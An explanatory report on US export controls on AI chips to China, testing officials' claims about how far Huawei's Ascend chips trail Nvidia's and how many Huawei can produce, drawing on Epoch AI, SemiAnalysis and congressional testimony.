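# US officials' claims about Huawei's AI chip output and China's chip gap

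## The export controls and the officials who speak for them

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The restrictions first targeted particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment and designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line. Since October 2022 they have applied to the whole country. US officials have defended the restrictions, tightened them and partly undone them. They have also made conflicting claims, sometimes within one administration, about how far Chinese chips trail American ones, how many AI chips Huawei can produce, and whether selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on them. Judging these claims requires knowing how AI chips are made, what the rules withheld and when, and what the rules were for.

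### How an AI chip is made

People use "chip" to mean either a die (a single piece of silicon) or the finished package that goes into a server. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, distinguishes between the two. Here "AI chip" means the finished package.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip field, designs its processors but owns no factory to make them. Huawei designs its Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Both companies need a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading foundry. Huawei also used TSMC until American rules cut it off, and it now relies mostly on SMIC, the leading foundry in mainland China.

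The foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. How densely it can pack transistors depends on its process node, or generation of manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. The densest nodes require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC has to use an older kind of machine and expose the same layer several times. Its best process in mass production is 7 nm class, while TSMC makes Nvidia's 2026 generation on a 3 nm process.

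Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. If D were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 45 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 26 per cent of 665 mm² dies. Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the die smaller to improve yield.

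Leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic, because arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them quickly. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are major producers, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced only a small amount at the start of 2026. In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts logic dies and memory on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and joins them through thousands of tiny connections. A fault at this stage wastes every good part in the package. Nvidia's Blackwell holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's 910C also holds two logic dies, so counting dies gives twice the number of finished chips, even before allowing for failures.

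### The controls from 2019 to 2024

In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put Huawei on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to ship controlled goods to a listed organisation. The listing denied Huawei direct American supply, but TSMC could still make Huawei's designs. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, recalls that Huawei was in a strong position at the time: it launched the first Ascend 910, a 7 nm chip made by TSMC, in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm AI chip until 2020.

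In 2020, BIS extended the Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make with American equipment. This cut Huawei off from TSMC just as Beijing was ordering government agencies to replace foreign technology. Allen calls the cut-off temporary, and Huawei did later obtain TSMC dies through Chinese intermediaries. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found such dies in the 910C. The first Trump administration also kept EUV machines from Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, which had ordered one in April 2018. Allen thinks Chinese foundries might now be at or near parity with the world's best if they had these machines.

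In October 2022, BIS extended its controls from individual companies to China as a whole, covering advanced chips, the tools for making them, and supercomputers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the test for chips as a limit on total processing power combined with a threshold for interconnect speed, the rate at which one chip exchanges data with others. The premise was that AI capability depends on the processing power of each chip multiplied by the number of chips a data centre can link. For factories, BIS set the threshold at 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, with matching limits for memory. American firms could no longer freely equip Chinese plants past those thresholds, and they had to withdraw staff who were helping to run them.

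The original rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the interconnect, and sold China the result as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area, which covered both products. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, described the revision as an effort to curb China's progress in advanced AI. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less raw computing power but strong memory, so it was better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. The H20 was legal because the rule did not count memory. The second Trump administration reversed its position on the chip in 2025.

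In the last large round of controls, on 2 December 2024, BIS barred sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. It reached Korean producers through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. It also added more Chinese firms to the Entity List. Of all the measures, the HBM ban most directly affects how many Ascends Huawei can assemble, because Epoch AI finds that HBM is the binding limit on Huawei's production in 2026. But the ban came late, and *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) raised the possibility that Chinese stockpiling had already made the new rules partly obsolete. Epoch AI's later estimates partly support this. In its model, Huawei is still building 910Cs in 2026 with Samsung memory bought by the end of 2024.

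### The largest possible lead, and a small yard

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the doctrine behind these rules in a series of speeches. The first, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), came three weeks before the October 2022 rules. He told a technology summit that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He rejected that premise for certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them.

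In a speech at Georgetown University on 12 October 2022, days after the rules appeared, Sullivan used a metaphor that stuck, saying that the government was now implementing "small yard, high fence" (published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The yard is the set of technologies under control. Sullivan placed "chokepoints for foundational technologies" in it, meaning products or tools that a rival needs and cannot readily get elsewhere. The fence is export licensing and investment screening, and its height is how strict those measures are. A government can change how many technologies it controls without changing how strictly it controls them.

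The phrase was not new, as Sullivan said, and it began as an argument for fewer controls. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, from April 2010, criticised a Cold War system that "tries to protect too much" and had produced almost 130,000 licences in a year. The Obama administration's remedy was "to build high walls around a smaller yard". Robert Gates, the defence secretary, devised this approach and liked to quote Frederick the Great's maxim that to defend everything is to defend nothing, according to Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*. In 2019 Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, urged Congress to adopt a "small yard, high fence" approach and credited Gates, in testimony available on DigiChina. Gates had wanted to reduce the range of controls, but by 2022 Sullivan was using the slogan while expanding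 them.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) insisted that the added restrictions were few, calling them "tailored measures" on a narrow slice of technology. He denied Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and promised that controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance", while trade in general would continue. The Biden administration called this de-risking, as opposed to decoupling.

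Critics replied that the yard kept growing. The Diplomat (2024) counted 312 Chinese entities added to the Entity List from 2021 to March 2024, or about eight a month, against 288 in the four years of the first Trump administration, or six a month. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list records organisations while the yard consists of technologies, and a government could list a thousand buyers of a single machine. Triolo, a partner at a consultancy, addresses the technologies themselves in his 2026 essay *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. He argues that the 2022 threshold for logic chips, 16 or 14 nm, was not advanced even then, because leading firms were already producing at 7 and 5 nm. As the industry advances, a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary products every year.

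Triolo also argues that Sullivan's list of vital fields, which included biotechnology and clean energy, extended the restrictions to whole supply chains. This overstates what Sullivan said. He called leadership in those fields a national security imperative, but he named chips when he asked for the largest possible lead. CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) summarises an objection from Geoffrey Gertz that is harder to answer. Gertz held that the policy's two aims conflict, because a government cannot transform the technological contest with China and also leave the world economy undisturbed. Others thought the policy too limited. In one of the responses to the 2023 speech that Brookings collected, Oren Cass called a small yard inadequate and wanted decoupling.

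Sullivan answered in October 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024) he listed questions that officials put to themselves before imposing a control:

- Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
- Does the United States hold a distinct advantage in it that competitors will strain to erase, or is it itself behind and open to coercion?
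- Do competitors have immediate substitutes, from home or from third countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build around the control and sustain?

Sullivan concluded that the "yard" of technologies under export controls was small, "and we're not looking to expand it needlessly". Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024) records the discussion afterwards, in which he described the controls as one part of de-risking, alongside investment at home and more varied supply chains.

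This answer describes a method but sets no limit on the yard's size, and the word "needlessly" leaves room for any expansion that officials judge necessary. The standard had also become much broader. In 2023 he spoke of technology that could tilt the military balance, and in 2024 of technology that would "define national security and strategic competition". The question about substitutes matters most for what follows, because it makes the case for a chip control depend partly on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can deliver.

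### Two aims, and who spoke for them

The sliding scale that Sullivan rejected persisted. Suppose that each generation of chips doubles performance, and that Washington lets China buy whatever is two generations old. China can then always buy chips a quarter as powerful as the best. If Washington instead fixes the limit at a quarter of the power of today's best chip, the best chip China can buy will have a sixteenth of the leading chip's power after two generations and a sixty-fourth after four. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a mid-2025 note from a firm that researches the Chinese economy, calls this second policy "freeze-in-place". It widens the gap between the leading chips and those China can buy without any new rule, provided that the original limit holds and China cannot make up the difference with its own chips.

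Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, still defended that aim in January 2026. Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, told a House committee that the controls had sought to maintain and in some areas increase the American advantage, and that he believed they had succeeded. The best indication he gave was that Chinese officials had moved the controls to the top of their list of grievances, which is decent evidence that the controls hurt China but does not measure the American lead.

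The sliding scale returned in 2025 in a different form. Sullivan had described a limit that follows the American frontier at a set distance. Rhodium Group saw a version emerging under President Trump that follows Huawei instead, allowing Nvidia to sell better chips as Huawei's improve so that it can compete with them. Rhodium Group pointed out that this creates an awkward incentive, because Beijing could loosen American controls by helping its own chipmakers.

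The implications of low Huawei chip output therefore depend on the official's aim. If Huawei can make few chips, an official who wants the largest lead can argue that denying China US chips leaves it with a real shortage. For an official who favours export limits tied to Huawei, low output weakens the case for selling more, because Huawei offers less competition.

Four officials made most of the claims this report examines. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, oversaw BIS when she played down the Chinese-made chip in a Huawei phone. Jeffrey Kessler headed BIS as under secretary of commerce for industry and security when he gave Congress an estimate of Huawei's output in June 2025. Howard Lutnick was commerce secretary, and Kessler's superior, when he defended renewed sales of the H20 that July. David Sacks was then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar," a policy adviser who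 did not run a licensing office.

The last three officials served the same president, but his administration had no settled policy. Rhodium Group found that in mid-2025 it was loosening and tightening controls at the same time because of a lack of coordination between the White House, the National Security Council and BIS. While the White House was moving to allow H20 sales, BIS was drafting a rule to extend the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one.

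## How far behind: what officials meant by the gap

Officials who put China "years behind" in chips have meant at least three things. One is the process node, measured by how long after TSMC a Chinese foundry reaches a given transistor density. Another is the performance of a single chip, usually in petaflops, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second. A third is the performance of a whole system, made up of dozens or hundreds of chips linked by a fast network to work on one task. These measures can differ widely, because engineers can make up for a poor node by using more silicon per chip, and for weak chips by linking more of them. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead without specifying a measure.

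### Raimondo and the phone chip

On 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported within days that SMIC had made the phone's processor, according to Asia Times. The processor was a 7 nm chip, well past the 16 or 14 nm threshold that BIS had set for Chinese factories less than eleven months earlier.

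Raimondo's first response was about volume. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript of her testimony, *Chips on the Table* (2024), records her telling Representative Darrell Issa on 19 September 2023 that the announcement had upset her. She said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". A report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*, changed "manufacture" to "develop". But the phone had already shown that SMIC could develop a 7 nm chip, and Raimondo's doubt was about whether it could make them in quantity. She was describing only the evidence she had at the time, and by 2026 SMIC had 7 nm-class processes in mass production. In October 2023, she told a Senate committee that reports about the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed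 "different tools" for enforcement.

By the following April, Raimondo sounded much more confident. In CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), she took the phone as evidence that "the export controls are working", because its chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". She conceded the point when the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, suggested that "we" meant Taiwan, so the lag she described is mostly between a Chinese foundry and a Taiwanese one.

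"Years behind" was right as a statement about process nodes. TSMC was making 7 nm phone chips in 2018, including Huawei's Kirin 980, and SMIC's came about five years later. Nvidia had also moved past 7 nm by then. Its last 7 nm chip, the A100, came out in 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

Raimondo's inference from the lag that the controls were working is much weaker. China would also be behind if it had started behind and the controls had done little. Hawkins and Diaz (2024), in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*, pointed out that the chip was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China. The phone looks like a success for the controls when compared with the American frontier, but a failure when compared with the limit BIS set. Deciding between these readings requires an estimate of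 what SMIC would have made without the controls. Allen's judgement that Chinese foundries might be near parity if they had EUV machines is one such estimate, and it supports Raimondo. But the first Trump administration imposed the restriction on EUV machines, so the estimate leaves open how much the October 2022 rules added.

The Council on Foreign Relations drew the same inference in December 2025 from better evidence. The Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026, has less processing power than the earlier 910C by the measure used in the export rules. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The two chips therefore allow a comparison of Huawei before and after it lost a foreign supplier, which the phone did not. The Council treats the drop in processing power as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC, and the drop fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the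 die to improve yield. The evidence covers only one product, but the drop is hard to explain if the foundry restrictions had no effect.

Raimondo's last notable statement seems to contradict the one on CBS. In *Raimondo*, a Wall Street Journal interview published in December 2024, she told Ward and Fitch (2024) that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, "matters more than export controls". In the longer text, which Nenni reposted in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, the Journal reported that she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing, but regarded export controls as little more than "speed bumps". She also said of the Mate 60 that "it's not a very good phone".

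This was less of a reversal than it looked. In the September 2023 hearing she had already described export controls as defence and investment as offence, and said that offence "matters so much more". Controls that act as a speed bump can also be working, in the sense that they slow China down. But she did change how much credit she gave the controls for the gap, from a great deal on CBS to not much eight months later.

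### Sacks's two years and Ren's one generation

In June 2025 David Sacks told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that "China is not years and years behind us in AI" and suggested a gap of three to six months. The White House later explained that he had been talking about AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). The three-to-six-month estimate is therefore not evidence about Huawei, because a Chinese laboratory can train a good model on Nvidia chips.

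The following week, by the chronology in TrendForce's *Trump's AI Czar*, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that China was at most two years behind in semiconductor design and that Huawei was catching up fast, according to The Japan Times. On 20 June he broadened the claim to chips, hardware and chipmaking equipment together, and estimated Nvidia's lead over Huawei at one and a half to two years, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025).

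Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company's individual chips were still a generation behind. "The US has exaggerated Huawei's achievements," he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in an interview of 10 June (translated in Schneider 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). He was answering a question about a BIS warning in May that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls. Sacks had not yet given his two-year figure.

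Ren also made the much bolder claim that Huawei used clusters to compensate for single chips, and that with stacking and clustering its computing results matched the state of the art. His first remark was about the chip and this one was about the system, though Schneider saw a tension between them. Schneider also warned that nobody in this argument is neutral, because Nvidia's chief executive, who wants permission to sell in China, has reason to talk Huawei up, while Huawei and Beijing have reason to talk it down.

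Ren and Sacks gave similar estimates of the gap between single chips. Nvidia's H100 began shipping in 2022 and its successor, the B200, arrived in late 2024, so a generation was a little over two years. Both men probably underestimated the gap. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the 910C, still trailed the H100, which was by then three years old. The 910C had roughly four-fifths of the H100's computing power on paper, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 per cent as well.

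Sacks's claim is partly defensible where he limited it to chip design. Huawei's engineers have to work with an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's, and might do much better on an equal one, as they did in 2019, when TSMC still made their chips. No figure here separates design skill from manufacturing, so the claim he made to Bloomberg is hard to refute. The claim he made on Fox is easier to test because it included equipment. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, while ASML's customers already have such machines.

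### CloudMatrix 384 against NVL72

In December 2025, the argument shifted to whole systems. Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that this supported the decision to let China buy the H200. Bloomberg's account of the finding relies on one anonymous source.

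The published specifications make the finding plausible. CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while NVL72 holds 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that CloudMatrix delivers 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in training. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives 180 petaflops for the GB200 version of NVL72. The power figures come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Shilov), and the remaining figures are calculated by division.

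| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit petaflops per system | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| 16-bit petaflops per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 times |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Kilowatts per petaflop | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 times |

Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, each with 0.31 times the performance, for about 1.7 times the total performance. This advantage comes entirely from the number of chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that CloudMatrix also has more than 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read their memory).

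Whether Huawei's system "performed as well" also depends on the number format a task uses. Representing numbers with fewer bits trades precision for speed, which is especially useful for running finished models. heise online reports that NVL72 reaches 1,440 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. The 910C has no native 4-bit mode, so for work that tolerates low precision, Nvidia's system would have a lead of nearly five to one over the 300 petaflops that Huawei's reaches in 16-bit.

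John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected within days. In his letter of 12 December to Lutnick, he accepted that CloudMatrix beats NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, but said that it needed more than five times as many chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He also argued that the comparison missed the decisive factor, a country's total computing power. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

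Both of his points are sound, and the first matters because of the second. The number of chips in each machine would hardly matter to a buyer if Huawei could make as many as it liked. When chips are scarce, each CloudMatrix uses up 384 of them, and linking them adds no arithmetic capacity. How much this limits China depends on Huawei's output.

Despite Moolenaar's objection, Huawei did something difficult when it used thousands of optical links to join 384 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. In 2022 Nvidia announced a comparable system of 256 H100s, then shelved it as too costly, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. They think the extra electricity Huawei's system uses matters little in China, where power is plentiful and silicon is the constraint. Epoch AI considers large systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area. A Chinese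 company that already has enough Ascends could still have a machine in Nvidia's class despite the weakness of each chip, although Huawei's less mature software probably lowers the machine's performance in practice.

### The gap in 2026, in years and as a ratio

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 provide a check on all of these claims. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about one petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly half as much as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. In 4-bit arithmetic, the 950 delivers 2 petaflops and Nvidia's B300 delivers 13.5, or 6.75 times as much. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, with 4 terabytes per second for the better version of the 950 and 8 for the B300. If the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, both provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

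Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's later summary, puts the gap at around four years. That is about twice Sacks's estimate, and Huawei has not gained on Nvidia since he warned that it was catching up fast. Raimondo's vaguer "years behind" is true of chips as well as nodes. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's 2026 generation fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030.

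But it also projects that the ratio between the two companies' best chips will grow from 6.75 to about 17.5 in 2027. A steady four-year lag with a growing ratio means that Nvidia's progress is speeding up, and Huawei is repeating an earlier, slower stretch of it. If Huawei's best chip always matches Nvidia's best from four years earlier, the ratio between them is the factor by which Nvidia improved in those four years. That ratio stays the same if Nvidia improves at a constant yearly rate. A ratio of 6.75 corresponds to gains of about 61 per cent a year, and a ratio of 17.5 to slightly more than doubling every year.

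Some of the projected jump is due to the timing of chip releases. The ratio of 17.5 compares a new Nvidia chip of about 35 petaflops with the same 2-petaflop Ascend 950, because Huawei had scheduled its next chip, the 960, for the end of 2027. For 2028, when the 960 becomes the comparison, Epoch AI puts the ratio between 9 and 18. The Council on Foreign Relations had also projected a seventeenfold gap by late 2027, but it relied on the same two companies' published plans, so its projection adds little independent support. Somala and Bye note that Huawei has since presented a faster schedule, in September 2026, and they describe a target of seven times the performance over two generations, where Epoch AI's longer report had expected four. They still put the lag at around four years, which makes it a safer figure to quote than any particular ratio.

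The ratio does determine how many chips Huawei would need to repeat the CloudMatrix result. Huawei would need 486 Ascend 950s to match the 4-bit arithmetic of 72 B300s. It would need 1,260, more than three times as many chips as CloudMatrix links, to match 72 of the 35-petaflop chips. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips and a later one of 15,488, but Epoch AI finds that the company cannot keep every connection at full speed among thousands of chips, so distant chips would have to share slower and possibly congested routes. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures that would show how much this would reduce performance.

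## How many chips: Kessler's 200,000 and the rival estimates

The Trump administration has given two estimates of Huawei's output that are hard to reconcile. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Six months later, according to a press report, officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" of a single Ascend model in 2026.

### The figure given to Congress

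Lutnick used the number first, at a budget hearing on 4 June 2025. Senator Chris Coons asked him how many advanced chips China would make that year, and mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000. Lutnick thought it was "probably closer to 200,000", according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He used units loosely in the same exchange, giving American output as 200,000 wafers and then calling a planned 1.2 million wafers "chips" before correcting himself. TrendForce (2025), citing Bloomberg, described the Chinese 200,000 as advanced chips of the kind used in AI training or smartphones. The figure can hardly include phone processors, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones.

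Kessler made the claim more precise on 12 June, before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga asked him whether Lutnick's number was the government's formal assessment, and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that the department assessed Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025" to be "at or below 200,000", and projected that most or all of those chips would go to companies within China, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He warned that China was investing huge amounts and catching up quickly, and said "it's critical for us not to have a false sense of security".

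Representative Ami Bera called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number". Neither Reuters nor Zafar reports that Kessler explained how his department reached it. Some coverage also omitted the qualifier that 200,000 was a ceiling. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented it as the number of chips Huawei "will be able to make".

### What limits the number of finished chips

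Kessler spoke of capacity, the most that a supply chain could make in a year. Other estimates count dies, finished packages, or shipments (packages that reach customers). Capacity should normally be at least as large as shipments, but a company that builds chips from parts it bought earlier can ship more than its current suppliers could support.

Huawei is such a company, so a useful formula has to include its stockpiles:

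N = p × min(D / d, M / h)

N is the number of working packages. D is the number of usable logic dies, and d is the number of dies in each package. M is the number of HBM stacks, and h is the number of stacks in each package. Both D and M include new and stockpiled parts. The smaller of the two ratios sets the limit because every package needs both logic and memory. p is the share of packages that survive assembly, which Epoch AI assumes is 80 per cent.

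A 910C has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If every package works, 200,000 of them need 400,000 good dies and 1.6 million stacks. A standard 300 mm wafer fits roughly 80 dies of this size, excluding partial dies at the edge. At an assumed yield of 40 per cent, SMIC would get 32 good dies from each wafer and would need 12,500 wafers, or about 1,000 a month. With Epoch AI's packaging losses, it would need about 1,300 a month.

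In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, an estimate they call conservative. Even if only one die in ten worked, 400,000 good dies would take about 4,200 wafers a month, or 9 per cent of that capacity. SMIC gave most of its advanced lines to other products, partly because small phone processors yield better and made more business sense. A low Ascend count could therefore reflect how SMIC divided its wafers, but it is hard to explain a figure of 200,000 by a physical shortage of wafers.

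### The stockpiles and the estimates for 2025

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei also had more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. The 910C uses two of these dies, and the older 910B uses one. If all 2.9 million dies went into 910Cs, they would be enough for 1.45 million packages before any losses.

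The memory stockpile was about as large in proportion. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. It shipped seven million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the HBM ban and the deadline for full compliance. The press and the government had signalled for months that a ban was coming.

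Patel and colleagues estimate that with these parts Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They call the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is similar, at 800,000, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's model of Huawei's memory also starts from a stockpile of roughly 13 million stacks and uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT.

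Other estimates were lower. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025. It also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for that year, which would nearly support Kessler's claim. But Patel and colleagues forecast nearly the same range, 250,000 to 300,000, for 2026. The Council treats 800,000 chips as a very aggressive assumption for 2025, but that number is close to Patel and colleagues' central estimate.

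### Whether the figures can be reconciled

Without the Commerce Department's method, any attempt to reconcile the estimates is conjecture. The most promising explanation is that Kessler counted only chips with dies made in China. Moolenaar took the figure that way in a 25 August letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), writing that the department expected Huawei to "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000 Ascends. But "indigenously" was Moolenaar's word, and Kessler's reported answer has no such limit. Kessler did know that Huawei had foreign dies, because the Senate Banking Committee had questioned him about them when he was a nominee, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei obtained hundreds of thousands of chips from TSMC*.

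Whether this reading makes Kessler's figure correct depends on how many dies SMIC made, which outside analysts dispute. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would go unused for lack of memory. If they are right, 200,000 was far too low even for domestic dies alone. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Cs, in which case the 200,000 ceiling easily holds. The teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C gives some support to the Council's view, but taking a few chips apart cannot establish where Huawei got the dies for hundreds of thousands.

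Kessler may have meant only the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, but Patel and colleagues' estimate for that chip alone is more than three times his ceiling. Timing might instead explain the difference, since he spoke three months before they published, while SMIC was still expanding. But Huawei had acquired both stockpiles by the end of 2024, and if it shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, a total of 200,000 in 2025 would have been a fall of about 60 per cent. Such a fall would be hard to reconcile with his own warning that China was catching up quickly.

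Kessler's number may have been right as a ceiling on domestic production, but it was probably only about a quarter of the Ascends that Huawei would produce in 2025 from all sources. Even the more modest reports of Huawei's plans gave higher numbers.

### The forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 disagreed on whether output would rise or fall. Patel and colleagues expected a collapse because they thought Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Logic was not the constraint in their model, since Huawei could have made more than five million with enough memory. They also pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This is useful evidence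 about the bottleneck because it does not depend on a model of wafers and yields.

Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* relays Bloomberg's account, from an unnamed insider, that US officials believed Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Huawei was reportedly preparing to make 600,000. The officials' estimate implies at least a tenfold increase in one year from Kessler's ceiling of 200,000.

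By the formula, two million 910Cs, about the least that "a few million" can mean, need four million good dies. At a 40 per cent yield, that takes about 10,400 wafers a month, or a sixth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2026, so making the logic dies is feasible. But two million 910Cs also need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than the whole stockpile at its largest. The officials may have been estimating how many chips Huawei could make if memory were plentiful, though that too is conjecture.

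Moolenaar challenged the estimate from the opposite direction in his December letter. He argued that because the 910C contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, China would now have to make the chip domestically, and that it was "far from clear" that it could do so at scale or at all. The House Select Committee on China letter also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. If so, logic chips were scarcer than Patel and colleagues supposed, at least for Huawei's domestic rivals.

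Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, about five times what Patel and colleagues had forecast for the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM can support about 240,000 chips, close to the earlier forecast. Almost all of the difference comes from a chip that doesn't use HBM and from supplies of foreign memory that lasted longer than expected.

The chip without HBM is the 950PR, one of the two versions of the Ascend 950. Patel and colleagues had considered whether Huawei would switch to slower kinds of memory, but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR for a narrower use called prefill, the stage in which a model processes the whole prompt before generating the reply piece by piece (decode). Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slow memory does less harm there. Huawei kept its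 scarce HBM for the other version, the 950DT, which suits decode. The 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, and Epoch AI infers that it is probably akin to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already made in quantity. Part of the evidence is a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

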